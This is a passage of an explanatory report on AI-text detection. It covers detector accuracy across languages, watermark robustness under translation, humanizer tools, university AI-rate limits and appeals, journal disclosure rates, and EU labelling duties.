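*Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) reports a test in 18 languages in which the detectors Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did very badly in Chinese, Arabic, Greek and languages written in Cyrillic. They also did poorly in Czech and Polish, which use many accented letters. The paper attributes this to fragmented tokens, which make the probabilities less stable. Its own detector, which shuffles a text and measures how much the perplexity changes, missed 8.7% of AI texts on average, with almost no false positives.

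Word forms add to the problem because a Tamil or Russian word can take many endings, so each form appears less often in a model's training data and is harder to predict. Chinese has few endings but puts no spaces between words, so the tokenizer has to split the text without marked word boundaries.

A threshold chosen for English may also be wrong for another language. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how predictable human and AI texts were to a language model. In English, the averages correspond to a perplexity of about 12.0 for human text and 8.3 for AI text. In Chinese they were closer, at 11.8 and 9.6, and individual texts varied more. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best threshold for English would catch about 71% of English AI texts but only 55% of Chinese ones. It would wrongly flag 35% of English human texts and 39% of Chinese ones. The language model was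 Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, so a shortage of Chinese training data is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Results by language

Wu and colleagues tested 12 detectors on 3.46 million texts in eight languages, after training or calibrating each detector on the same data. They report F1, which combines the share of texts a detector catches with the share of its labels that are right. The multilingual classifier mDeBERTa scored above 99% in every language. Across the four detectors compared by language, the average was highest in Arabic (85.6%) and lowest in Russian and English (both 80.5%). German, French, Spanish and Portuguese together averaged 83.5%. English therefore has no built-in advantage once a detector has learned from other languages too.

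mDeBERTa also scored 97.6% on languages missing from its training data. But when it had to recognize a third category, human text that a chatbot had refined, it scored 97% on familiar languages and only 76% on unfamiliar ones.

Paraphrasing lowered detection scores more than a change of language did. It cut mDeBERTa's score to 73%, and to 64% with a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts. Average scores under attack varied little by language, from 41% in Russian to 47% in Chinese. Some of the paraphrases were probably poor. One paraphraser's output had a perplexity of about 67, compared with 9 for human text, so its wording was probably garbled enough for a reader to notice.

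Detectors built for English did especially badly in a test on Chinese text. In *C-HAT-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six models continue Chinese texts from their first 30 tokens. Two English detectors, OpenAI's old RoBERTa detector and RADAR, had AUROCs of 0.48 and 0.54, about the same as guessing. Binoculars reached 0.87, and BLOOMZ-3B, a classifier built on a multilingual model, reached 0.98. When the models instead lightly rewrote complete human texts, Binoculars fell to 0.63 and BLOOMZ-3B to 0.67. Because these texts began as human work, the drop shows how hard AI polishing is to detect in Chinese, not how well humanizers work there.

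In *IndicDetect*, Devalla, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied three Indian languages that have far less training text than English. They trained or calibrated detectors on unaltered texts, then edited the AI texts in seven ways, including substituting synonyms, adding misspellings, and translating the texts into Chinese and back. The table compares Binoculars with XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a trained multilingual classifier, before and after the edits.

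| Language | Binoculars, AUROC | XLM-RoBERTa, AUROC | XLM-RoBERTa, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 0.86 → 0.72 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 98% → 96% |
| Tamil | 0.90 → 0.70 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 94% → 82% |
| Hindi | 0.76 → 0.36 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 96% → 61% |

In Hindi, Binoculars usually rated the edited AI texts as more human than the human-written ones. XLM-RoBERTa still gave nearly every edited AI text a higher AI score than the human texts, but its threshold no longer separated the two groups well. A new threshold could recover most of the lost performance if the developer knew which edits to expect.

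These averages are a poor guide to how humanizers perform, because one of the seven edits deletes characters at a stated rate of 50%, which would spoil most essays. Some of the Telugu and Hindi "human" texts may also be AI-written, since only the Tamil collection was limited to work from before 2022. None of the three benchmarks tested a commercial humanizer, and the English results for those tools may not apply to other languages.

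### AI limits for Chinese theses

Many Chinese universities limit a thesis's "AI rate", the share of the text that a detector attributes to AI. Students who exceed the limit can't go on to blind review or the oral defense, according to Huanqiu's *毕业论文将检测AIGC率 今后该如何界定使用边界?* (2026). Sichuan University allows 20% in the humanities and 15% in science, engineering and medicine. Guangxi Normal University, Hebei University of Engineering and Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics allow 40%, while Nanjing Tech University lets each college decide. Postgraduates often face stricter limits than undergraduates, according to Hu and Zhang's *Universities’ AI Detection Thresholds Draw Student Complaints Over False Positives* (2026).

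China's law on academic degrees treats ghostwriting as misconduct for which a university can withhold or revoke a degree. In *AIGC检测介入学位论文AI代写的技术审视与法理反思*, 王 (2026) writes that universities generally count AI ghostwriting as misconduct too, and use detection results from outside companies as their main test. These companies include CNKI, Wanfang and VIP, which also sell plagiarism checks. A student at the Communication University of China complained to Huanqiu that the AI rate, unlike CNKI's plagiarism check, has no published standard.

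Students also say that detectors flag their own writing. One in Henan told 海峡都市报 (2025), a newspaper in Fujian, that he had typed every word of his thesis himself and still got an AI rate of 70%. The newspaper also reported high scores for Zhu Ziqing's essay *Moonlight over the Lotus Pond* and Liu Cixin's story *The Wandering Earth*. High scores for famous works are weak evidence of how detectors treat theses, because the works may be in a language model's training data, as with the Declaration of Independence.

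If the Henan student's account is right, random mistakes can't explain his score. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of human passages independently, a thesis of 200 passages would average 10 wrong flags and almost never reach the 30 needed to hit a 15% limit. A human thesis that scores 70% must have a style that the detector mistakes for AI in most passages, so changing a few sentences is unlikely to help.

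Sichuan's stricter limit for science could make this worse. If Chinese detectors share Pangram's weakness on technical prose and equations, science students would be the most likely to be falsely flagged while also facing the stricter limit.

The limits have created a market for services that promise to lower the AI rate (降AI率), either with software or by hand. These services do the same job as humanizers, but their customers include people trying to lower the score of text they wrote themselves. The Fujian newspaper found more than 3.8 million posts on one social media platform related to high AI rates in theses, though that count may include advertisements. Students told reporters they had paid for repeated tests and rewrites, and some said the rewriting had made their theses worse.

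A fixed limit also helps people who did use AI. Under a 40% limit, a student whose chatbot wrote the entire thesis needs to disguise only three-fifths of it. A student who wrote their own thesis but scores 45% has to rewrite parts of it or miss the defense. In both cases, the university learns only whether the score is low enough, not who wrote the thesis.

### Writers working in a second language

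The best-known evidence that detectors are biased against second-language writers comes from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which is a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency test, and on essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, but almost none of the American ones.

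The two groups of writers differed in age, education and essay topic as well as language, so Liang and colleagues also tested reworded versions of the same essays. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and far more of the American essays after it simplified them. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged also had unusually low perplexity, which suggests that the detectors were flagging essays for their limited vocabulary.

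Turnitin replied that its detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). This is the company's own finding, but it is plausible because short texts give any detector less evidence. News reports still cite the 2023 result, although most leading products have changed their methods since then. In May 2026, The Young Reporter (2026), a student newspaper in Hong Kong, used it in an article on the reliability of current detectors.

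The results of a much larger study, Park, Jeong and Kim's *Style as a Confound* (2026), are more complicated. They collected 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, each with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor, and ran 13 publicly available research detectors on both versions. The table shows the share of manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 that each of five detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written.

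| Detector | Original | Professionally edited |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

With better English, the same research therefore scored as more human on MAGE but more like AI on Fast-DetectGPT. A writer who pays for editing can't predict which way the score will move without knowing which detector the journal uses.

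The study can't show whether detectors treat native English writers better, because it includes no manuscripts by them. RADAR's 88% could be due to second-language English or to academic prose in general. Park and colleagues used the detectors' default settings and tested no commercial products. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

Together, the two studies show that some detectors react strongly to how polished the English is, even when a person wrote every word, but they leave open how often today's commercial detectors wrongly flag second-language writers.

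In the 2023 experiment, detectors rated essays as more human after ChatGPT had revised them, which suggests an unfortunate remedy for honest writers who are falsely flagged. A humanizer can revise an essay in the same way and may also correct the grammar. But it adds AI wording to an essay that had none, so a detector trained on that tool's output could later flag the essay with good reason.

### Watermarks in other languages

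A watermark can be easier to detect in some languages than in others, even though watermark detectors don't assess style. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested six watermarking methods on three open models in 11 languages, at a false positive rate of 1%. One was SynthID-Text, the method behind Google's and Anthropic's watermarks. Its detector caught at least 99% of watermarked texts in every language when base models continued a given sentence.

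Rates were lower when chat versions of the models answered prompts by native speakers, which is closer to how people use Gemini or Claude.

| Model | SynthID-Text, average of 11 languages | SynthID-Text, worst language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94% | 79% |
| Mistral | 91% | 78% |
| Gemma | 60% | 42% |

Detection wasn't consistently worst in any one language or best in English. One green-list method caught 82% of a base model's watermarked Hindi texts but only 17% of its English ones. Detection rates depended partly on how reliably the model kept to the language of the prompt, and also on the threshold. In one case, a shared threshold caught no watermarked text in any language, while separate thresholds caught 80% on average.

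*TextSeal* (2026) detected its watermark most easily in Arabic and Chinese and least easily in Japanese, where it identified 51% of watermarked answers. The paper attributes weaker detection to the lower entropy of Chinese, Japanese and Korean scripts, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese was among the languages where detection was easiest.

Watermarking can also reduce text quality more in other languages than in English. English never had the greatest loss with any method or model that Nemecek and colleagues used. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), Spanish, French and Russian texts lost more of their meaning than English texts with equally strong watermarks, although the automatic measure of meaning may be less accurate in those languages.

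### What translation does to a watermark

A watermark is a pattern in particular tokens, and translating an English essay into French replaces nearly all of them. Rijo reports that OpenAI's textGrain signal mostly disappears in translation, and Android Authority lists translation among the changes that can make Claude's watermark undetectable. Translation may affect ordinary detectors less. In tests by Wu and colleagues, translating AI text into another language and back reduced detection less than any other attack.

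*Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced X-SIR, a watermarking method designed to survive translation. It groups words that mean the same in different languages and treats the words in each group alike, so if "cold" is on the green list, the French "froid" is too. This greatly improved detection after translation. But *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?* (Mohamed and Gubri, 2025) found that such methods fail in languages with less training data, because the tokenizer has too few whole words to group.

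Mohamed and Gubri propose translating the suspect text back instead. Their detector searches 133 candidate languages for the one in which the watermark reappears. But each translation tested adds a chance of a false match. If the tests were independent and each had a 1% false positive rate, checking an unmarked text in all 133 languages would produce at least one match 74% of the time, so the detector needs a much stricter threshold for each test.

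Some experimental watermarks survive translation better. *DenMark* (2026) reports detection rates of about 95% after GPT-4o-mini translated marked English text into Chinese and back, at a false positive rate of 1%. But a round trip is an easier test than leaving the text in Chinese, because it can restore many of the original words. DenMark is also designed for diffusion language models, which don't write from left to right as most chatbots do.

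Translation can also add a watermark. Anthropic says Claude's translations carry Claude's watermark. The mark is the same whether a student wrote the original alone or had another chatbot write it. A university that treats the mark as proof of AI authorship would therefore put honest second-language writers at particular risk of false accusation.

The new mark may be too weak to detect in a short translation. Intento, a translation company, gives the example of a line with an invoice's number and due date, which a person and a machine would translate identically. The company considers detection plausible only for long prose that one watermarking model translates in a single pass.

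## What do the tools mean for universities, journals and publishers?

Humanizers make AI detection less fair as well as less effective. Detectors still flag some innocent students, along with students who used a chatbot and didn't disguise it, but they mostly miss students who used an effective humanizer. Authors and journalists often don't need a humanizer, because nobody asks about AI use they don't declare.

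### Who gets caught

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by chatbots. If its detector catches 95% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones, it flags 190 AI essays and 8 human essays.

If half of the 200 students use a humanizer, the detector might catch only 4% of their essays, the best rate that Karr and colleagues measured against Undetectable AI. It would then flag 95 undisguised AI essays, 4 humanized ones and the same 8 human ones.

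| | Nobody humanizes | Half humanize | All 200 humanize |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged | 190 | 99 | 8 |
| Human essays flagged | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 4% | 7% | 50% |

When half of the students who submit chatbot essays humanize them, 103 of the 107 flagged students didn't use a humanizer. A student who submits a chatbot's essay unchanged has a 95% chance of being flagged. Humanizing it cuts that chance to 4%, only four times an innocent student's risk. The university therefore mainly punishes students who didn't know about humanizers, didn't pay for one or didn't think they had anything to hide.

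The example assumes a humanizer that can evade detection. In the 2025 test of StealthGPT, Pangram still caught at least 95% of the rewritten passages, and at that rate humanizing would hardly change the totals. If flags fell from 198 one year to 107 the next, a university couldn't easily tell whether students had stopped using AI or started using humanizers, because it sees only the flags.

Permitted AI use makes the problem worse. Suppose the rules let students polish their own essays with a chatbot, and 100 of the 800 honest students do so. Karr and colleagues' two detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the abstracts that Gemini had only polished. At those rates, the university would get 38 to 80 extra flags on students who had followed the rules, compared with 99 on students who had broken them. Detectors may perform differently on student essays than on published abstracts, but the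 data support the researchers' conclusion that honest AI editing carried a higher risk of sanction than cheating with a humanizer.

The risk also varies between subjects. Among abstracts published from 2023 to 2025, which the researchers had not altered, Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Some authors may have used AI, so these may not all be errors. A university that applied one threshold to every subject could still investigate far more theologians than chemists.

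### Universities that have dropped detectors

Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Davis (2026) told instructors in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* that the university had run 148,547 pieces of work through Turnitin in one term, so a 1% false positive rate would mean about 1,485 wrong flags. That figure assumes students wrote all of the work themselves, but the number would still be in the hundreds or more unless most of it was AI-generated.

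Davis also reported that in a third of the AI cases that went before the university's hearing boards from 2023 to 2025, the board found the student not responsible because the accuser's only evidence was a detector result. The memo mentions humanizers too, as one side of a "cat and mouse game" in which detectors have had mixed results.

Davis also complains that Turnitin shows its AI score to instructors but not to students, who therefore can't raise a problem before they submit. Showing students the score would help the honest ones, but it would also let humanizer users test each rewrite against the detector their instructor uses.

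Several other universities have switched off Turnitin's AI detector. The University of Waterloo in Canada did so in September 2025, and Curtin University in Australia did so on all its campuses from January 2026, according to its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025). The University of the Free State in South Africa followed in July but kept Turnitin's plagiarism check (du Toit, 2026).

A count of universities leaving Turnitin would overstate how many have concluded that detectors don't work, because some have other reasons for leaving. Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) cites the Canadian university's budget, privacy and equity as well as doubts about the software. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) reports that the English university will leave after the 2026–27 academic year because it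 fears that Turnitin could train AI on students' work, an accusation the company denies.

Much of the evidence behind these decisions is old. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites three papers from 2023 and 2024 to support its claim that detectors are unreliable. Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) argues that British universities should stop using detectors as their main evidence, and cites a test in which detectors averaged 39.5% accuracy on unaltered AI text. Leading detectors now catch almost all unaltered AI text. The better arguments today are that humanizers let the most determined cheats evade detection, and that detectors can't tell an essay polished by AI from one written by AI.

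Universities can also ban humanizers directly, and the University of Victoria in Canada has a rule that covers them without naming them. Under UVic's *Policy FAQs*, a student whose instructor prohibits a tool may not use it to "manipulate, revise, correct or alter" their work. This wording is broad enough that the university does not have to distinguish humanizers from paraphrasers, but it also covers grammar checkers. The university bars detector results as evidence in misconduct cases, so instructors need other evidence that a student used a humanizer.

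### Why some teachers want to keep them

The WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) records objections from some Washington State instructors to losing the detector in the middle of a term. They had used the score as a reason to look closer, for example by comparing an essay with the student's earlier work. The university already prohibited accusations based on a score alone, so they thought it was removing a useful tool because some people had misused it. They also asked how the university had measured the student distress that Davis cited, and complained that it was buying more AI products while giving them little help with unauthorized use.

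The example of 1,000 essays supports their case. Talking to every student for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, while talking to only the 107 flagged students would take about 18. If these conversations always revealed who wrote the essay, the university would identify 99 AI users among the flagged students, but only about 21 among 107 students chosen at random.

Random selection does have the advantage of giving every AI user the same 11% chance of a conversation, whether or not they humanized the essay. A university could combine the two methods by following up on flagged essays and also checking some randomly chosen students whose essays weren't flagged.

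Teachers will still suspect students of using AI if a university removes its detection software. Most people do little better than chance at recognizing AI text, so a teacher who relies on instinct could make more false accusations than one with a good detector. Doing nothing could also teach students that they can get top grades with AI and get away with it. Jim Samuel, who researches AI at Rutgers University, said this would be "very counter-productive", according to the Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026).

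Turnitin argues that humanizers change the offense from "merely using AI to actively concealing it", as quoted in THE Journal's *New Turnitin Bypasser Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools* (2025). A detector that reliably recognized a humanizer's output would provide some evidence of intent, which an ordinary AI score does not. But students also run their own writing through humanizers because they fear a false accusation, so even a correct result wouldn't prove that a chatbot wrote the essay.

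People don't always treat a score as only a lead, which weakens the faculty's argument. Washington State's ban on accusations based only on a score didn't stop instructors from making them, although the hearing boards rejected them. Even a rejected accusation can be hard on a student. In a comment on Aformeziem's post, an employee of Studiosity, which sells study support to universities, cites a 2026 survey in which 75% of students who used AI were stressed about false accusations. Among international students, the figure was 81%.

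Universities that drop detectors usually say they will change their assessments instead. The University of the Free State is encouraging staff to add oral, practical and reflective components. Such assessments work whether or not a humanizer can fool a detector, but they cost more. Charles Knight, another commenter on Aformeziem's post, calls the take-home essay "the massproduced hamburger of assessment". Aformeziem agrees that every credible alternative takes more staff time per student, and thinks this is why universities under financial pressure bought detectors.

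### Appeals and court cases

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) is the ombudsman for students in England and Wales. Its *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on a university that accuses a student of using AI. The university should show the student all the evidence, including the detector's report, and consider whether the apparent signs of AI might come from a disability or from writing in a second language.

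The OIA published summaries of six complaints on 15 July 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. In one, a university gave an autistic student zero for an essay after a detector flagged it. The same software had flagged the student's work before, and the university had accepted that the work was human-written. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* criticizes the disciplinary panel for not properly considering the student's planning notes and for relying on earlier essays that it hadn't shared. The university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

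Another complaint came from an international student who performed poorly in an oral examination after a Turnitin flag. The student said a long time had passed since the submission, and admitted using Grammarly, believing the rules allowed it. The OIA upheld the complaint. But it rejected one from a student who admitted in an oral examination to using AI on a dissertation without declaring it on the submission form. That student's mark of zero stood.

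In January 2026, a New York court annulled a misconduct finding in *Newby v. Adelphi University*, calling it "without valid basis and devoid of reason". Turnitin had given a first-year student's history essay an AI score of 100%, while two other detectors had classed it as human. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the university hadn't meaningfully addressed those results. It had also denied the student an adviser and a proper hearing, and let the same administrator decide both the case and the appeal.

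That ruling doesn't prevent universities from using detectors, since much of it concerns Adelphi's failure to follow its own code. The two favorable results showed that detectors disagreed about the essay, but they were weaker evidence than they may seem, because a student who had humanized a chatbot's essay could often get similar results.

Universities have a stronger misconduct case when they have evidence besides a detector score. On 29 October 2026, Dubai's highest court upheld a master's student's dismissal over a law thesis. The student argued that AI detectors were unreliable, but a court-appointed expert had found references to judicial rulings that didn't exist. Ali (2026) reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that the court held that doubts about detectors did not invalidate the other evidence. A humanizer wouldn't have protected this student,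 because rewording the thesis wouldn't have fixed its false references.

*Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student successfully appealed an F for supposedly AI-generated work. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports that a University of Michigan student who sued over a similar accusation can't proceed under a pseudonym. Students who sue may therefore have to link their names permanently to the accusation.

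These cases can't show how often universities make mistakes, because they include only students who challenged a decision. The OIA says it still receives few complaints about AI, possibly because students are less likely to complain about a light penalty.

### What journals, newspapers and Wikipedia require

Most leading journals allow authors to use AI for writing but ask them to disclose it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without compulsory disclosure. The researchers found no policy for the other 1,529. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

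Disclosure rules vary. In its *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025), the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) asks anyone who used AI "to produce new text" in a conference abstract to add a sentence at the end saying so. IOP Publishing only encourages its authors to be transparent about AI use, according to Physics World, which it owns. Elsevier asks for a separate declaration in the manuscript.

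Computer science has some of the vaguest rules on disclosing AI use, even though its researchers build the tools. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found that 35 of 65 leading conferences had disclosure policies. None of the field's four main societies specified what a disclosure should contain. Two told authors to disclose any use of AI but gave little guidance on when or where.

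Newspapers usually have no public rule on AI use. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) looked for the AI policies of 200 American papers that had published articles flagged as containing AI text. Twelve allowed AI, two banned it, and the other 186 had no policy on their websites. The student-run *Michigan Daily*, one of the two with a ban, warns that it can fire staff who use generative AI to produce content.

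English-language Wikipedia has stricter rules than most publishers. Since August 2025, editors have been able to nominate suspected AI-generated articles for quick deletion, without the usual week or so of discussion. In March 2026 they prohibited using language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copyedit one's own text or translate from another language's Wikipedia. Since September, the site has also warned users who paste in text that still contains a chatbot's metadata. A humanizer would probably remove that metadata, but editors can delete a claim with a false source without showing that a chatbot wrote it.

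### How much AI use goes undeclared

Several studies compare the AI text that detectors find with the AI use that writers disclose. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale examined manuscripts submitted to the AACR's ten journals and found that 23% of the 11,959 abstracts from 2024 appeared to contain AI text. The publisher requires authors to disclose AI use, but fewer than 25% complied, according to a Nature report quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

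*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examines the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) covers economics working papers, which researchers circulate before formal publication. The table gives the share of apparent AI users who disclosed their AI use.

| Study | Texts | Basis for estimating AI use | Share that disclosed |
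|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 papers since 2023 | Word statistics for groups of papers | About 1 in 40 (early 2025) |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | 7,251 medical articles, 2022 to March 2025 | Originality flagged 195 | 6 of 195 (3%) |
| Russell and colleagues | 186,507 newspaper articles, summer 2025 | Pangram flagged 9.1%; team read 200 of these | 7 of 200 (3.5%) |
| Fourie | 24 series of economics papers, 2023 to October 2026 | A classifier trained on economics prose | About 1 in 8 |
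| Evanko and Di Natale, with Nature | Cancer research manuscripts, 2024 | Pangram flagged 23% of abstracts | Under 1 in 4 |

He and Bu's ratio is the roughest. Only 76 of their 75,172 papers (0.1%) disclosed AI writing help, although the share had risen to 0.43% by early 2025. A ratio of 40 to 1 implies that AI accounted for about 17% of content at that point. The share of papers with some AI text may have been higher, because papers can be partly AI-written. But the researchers looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgments sections, so they may have missed the separate declarations that Elsevier asks for.

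False positives matter most in the medical study, because so few articles were flagged. In the months before ChatGPT became popular, Originality flagged up to 2.2% of articles. Even an average false positive rate of 0.5% would account for about 36 of the 195 flags. The detector also missed nine of the 15 articles whose authors said they had used AI to write, although some may have used it only lightly.

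The newspaper figures are less vulnerable to this problem. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, or 0.1%. At that rate, about 190 of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles would be false positives. Three of the study's authors worked at Pangram, and the opinion articles came from three national papers, whose style differs from that of local news. But even a false positive rate many times higher wouldn't explain most of the flags.

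When a detector flags a text that has no AI disclosure, it doesn't always mean that someone broke a rule. Detectors can't distinguish text that AI generated from text that it polished, some journals don't require authors to disclose polishing, and most of the newspapers had no applicable rule. In one newspaper article that Pangram classed as human-written, a quotation appeared to be AI-generated, and the reporter may not have known. Disclosures can also cover uses of AI that detectors don't look for. About four in five of the economics disclosures that Fourie could classify covered tasks such as coding and data work, which helps explain why only one in seven papers with a disclosure was flagged.

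Humanizers would bias all these estimates in the same direction. Detectors miss most texts that have been successfully humanized, and the people who submit those texts are unlikely to disclose AI use, so the true share of AI users who disclose is probably lower than the table shows. Yet the detectors found plenty of AI text in journals and newspapers, which suggests that many writers who don't disclose AI use don't disguise it either.

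The newspaper study also shows why readers might want to know whether AI wrote an article. The team checked 100 articles that Pangram classed as AI-generated and 100 it classed as human-written. They found at least one made-up claim in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones.

### Do disclosure rules change behavior?

Disclosure rules don't seem to reduce AI use. He and Bu found that AI text increased just as fast in journals with AI policies as in those without. They suggest that the policies may still encourage some authors to disclose, and note that two-thirds of the disclosures appeared in journals with a policy. But about 70% of all the journals had a policy, so we would expect roughly that share even if policies had no effect. He and Bu didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too new to affect papers already in progress.

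The AACR's journals banned AI in peer review in late 2023, but the ban had a brief effect at best. Evanko and Di Natale report that detections in reviewers' comments fell by more than 50%, but their numbers fell from 46 to 34, a drop of only 26%. Detections then resumed their steady rise, and by 2024 nearly 5% of reviews appeared to contain AI text.

Asking authors directly seems to work better. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found AI disclosures in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025, concentrated at Elsevier, which has a separate declaration for them. Disclosure is also rising where there may be less pressure to disclose. On the medical preprint server medRxiv, it rose from 0.5% in 2023 to 3.6% in 2025, according to *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026). In economics, it had reached about one paper in five by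 late 2026. Fourie's own acknowledgments are unusually frank in stating that Gemini drafted the text and Claude edited it.

Disclosure rates are highest in computer science. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosures in 40% of papers accepted at the EMNLP 2025 conference and 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Authors most often disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code. The 109 researchers surveyed for the study considered these uses less important to disclose than help with hypotheses or study design. Authors may be most willing to disclose the uses they expect nobody to object to.

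A simple calculation shows why heavier users might stay silent. Let *d* be the cost of disclosing, such as lost trust or a harsher review, *p* the chance that someone discovers undisclosed use, and *F* the penalty if they do. An author who cares only about these costs will disclose when:

d < p × F

If a detector catches 95% of undisclosed AI text, the penalty only has to be slightly larger than what an author loses by disclosing to deter them from hiding it. If a humanizer cuts the chance of detection to 4%, the penalty has to be more than 25 times that loss. If a journal never checks, no penalty is large enough. Many authors have a conscience, which is probably why some still disclose, but a rule that relies on conscience puts honest authors at a disadvantage.

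Evidence on how disclosing AI use affects readers' trust is mixed. Russell and colleagues cite studies in which readers found news less credible when told that a machine wrote it. In one Pew report, 56% of Americans said they would feel less confident in an article if they knew AI wrote it, yet in another, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI wrote something. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe an experiment with research abstracts in which disclosure increased trust, because readers otherwise speculated about who had written the text. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by AI highest for clarity, and those written entirely by AI lowest for quality and trust. Writers who use AI lightly may therefore lose little by disclosing it, but those who rely on it heavily have the most to gain from not disclosing it.

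Candor about writing aids can count against students. In another of the OIA's cases, a student who spoke English as a second language told a misconduct panel about looking up synonyms on Google. According to Aformeziem, the panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint. A student who hears of such a case might reasonably decide not to mention any writing aid.

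Watermarks could create the same incentive. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* warns that readers may treat a watermark as a sign of wrongdoing, even when a scientist only asked Claude to put their own ideas into fluent English. The scientist would then have a reason to remove the watermark or choose a chatbot that doesn't add one.

Some researchers who don't disclose their AI use aren't trying to hide it. In a survey of 777 researchers that Mohapatra and Pruthi cite, one reason for not disclosing was that AI use had become normal. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose dividing research tasks into those where disclosure is mandatory, recommended or optional, and giving authors a standard form. Authors who had used AI only to polish their English could then leave it undisclosed without breaking a rule, and editors would get fewer trivial disclosures. The form would have less effect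 on someone who had a chatbot write the paper and then humanized it.

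## What do labelling and disclosure laws require of text?

EU law requires companies to mark the text their AI systems generate, and requires some publishers to tell readers when a text is AI-generated. China also requires labels on AI text, but California's main AI transparency law covers only images, video and audio. None of these laws requires students to tell a teacher that a chatbot wrote their essay, so universities depend on their own rules.

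### Two duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers (firms that supply AI systems) from deployers (organizations or professionals that use them). Article 50(2), whose amended text appears in EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video "in a machine-readable format" and to make them detectable as artificial. A watermark that readers can't see can meet this duty.

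Under Article 50(4), deployers that publish AI text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated or altered it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), readers must be able to see the label without any special tool, so a hidden watermark isn't enough.

The table applies the guidelines to some common cases.

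| Case | Must the provider mark the text? | Must the user disclose AI use? |
|---|---|---|
| A student has a chatbot write homework | Yes | No |
| A newspaper site posts an unchecked AI summary of a council decision | Yes | Yes |
| The same summary, after an editor checks it and the publisher takes responsibility | Yes | No |
| A novelist publishes an AI-generated fantasy novel | Yes | No |
| A campaigner self-publishes an unreviewed AI book on climate change | Yes | Yes |
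| A charity has AI correct the grammar of its annual report | No | No |

The Commission gives the homework case as an example of personal, non-professional use, which the deployer's duties don't cover. A job applicant's cover letter doesn't need a label either, because nobody publishes it. But "public interest" is broad enough to include most journalism. The Commission's list of topics ranges from politics and public health to any scientific or cultural development that people might debate.

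Both duties can apply to companies outside Europe. A provider based in the United States is covered if it offers its system in the EU, and usually also if people use the system's output there. But a provider that doesn't offer its system in the EU isn't covered just because an isolated text reaches Europe without its knowledge. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

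### Exceptions

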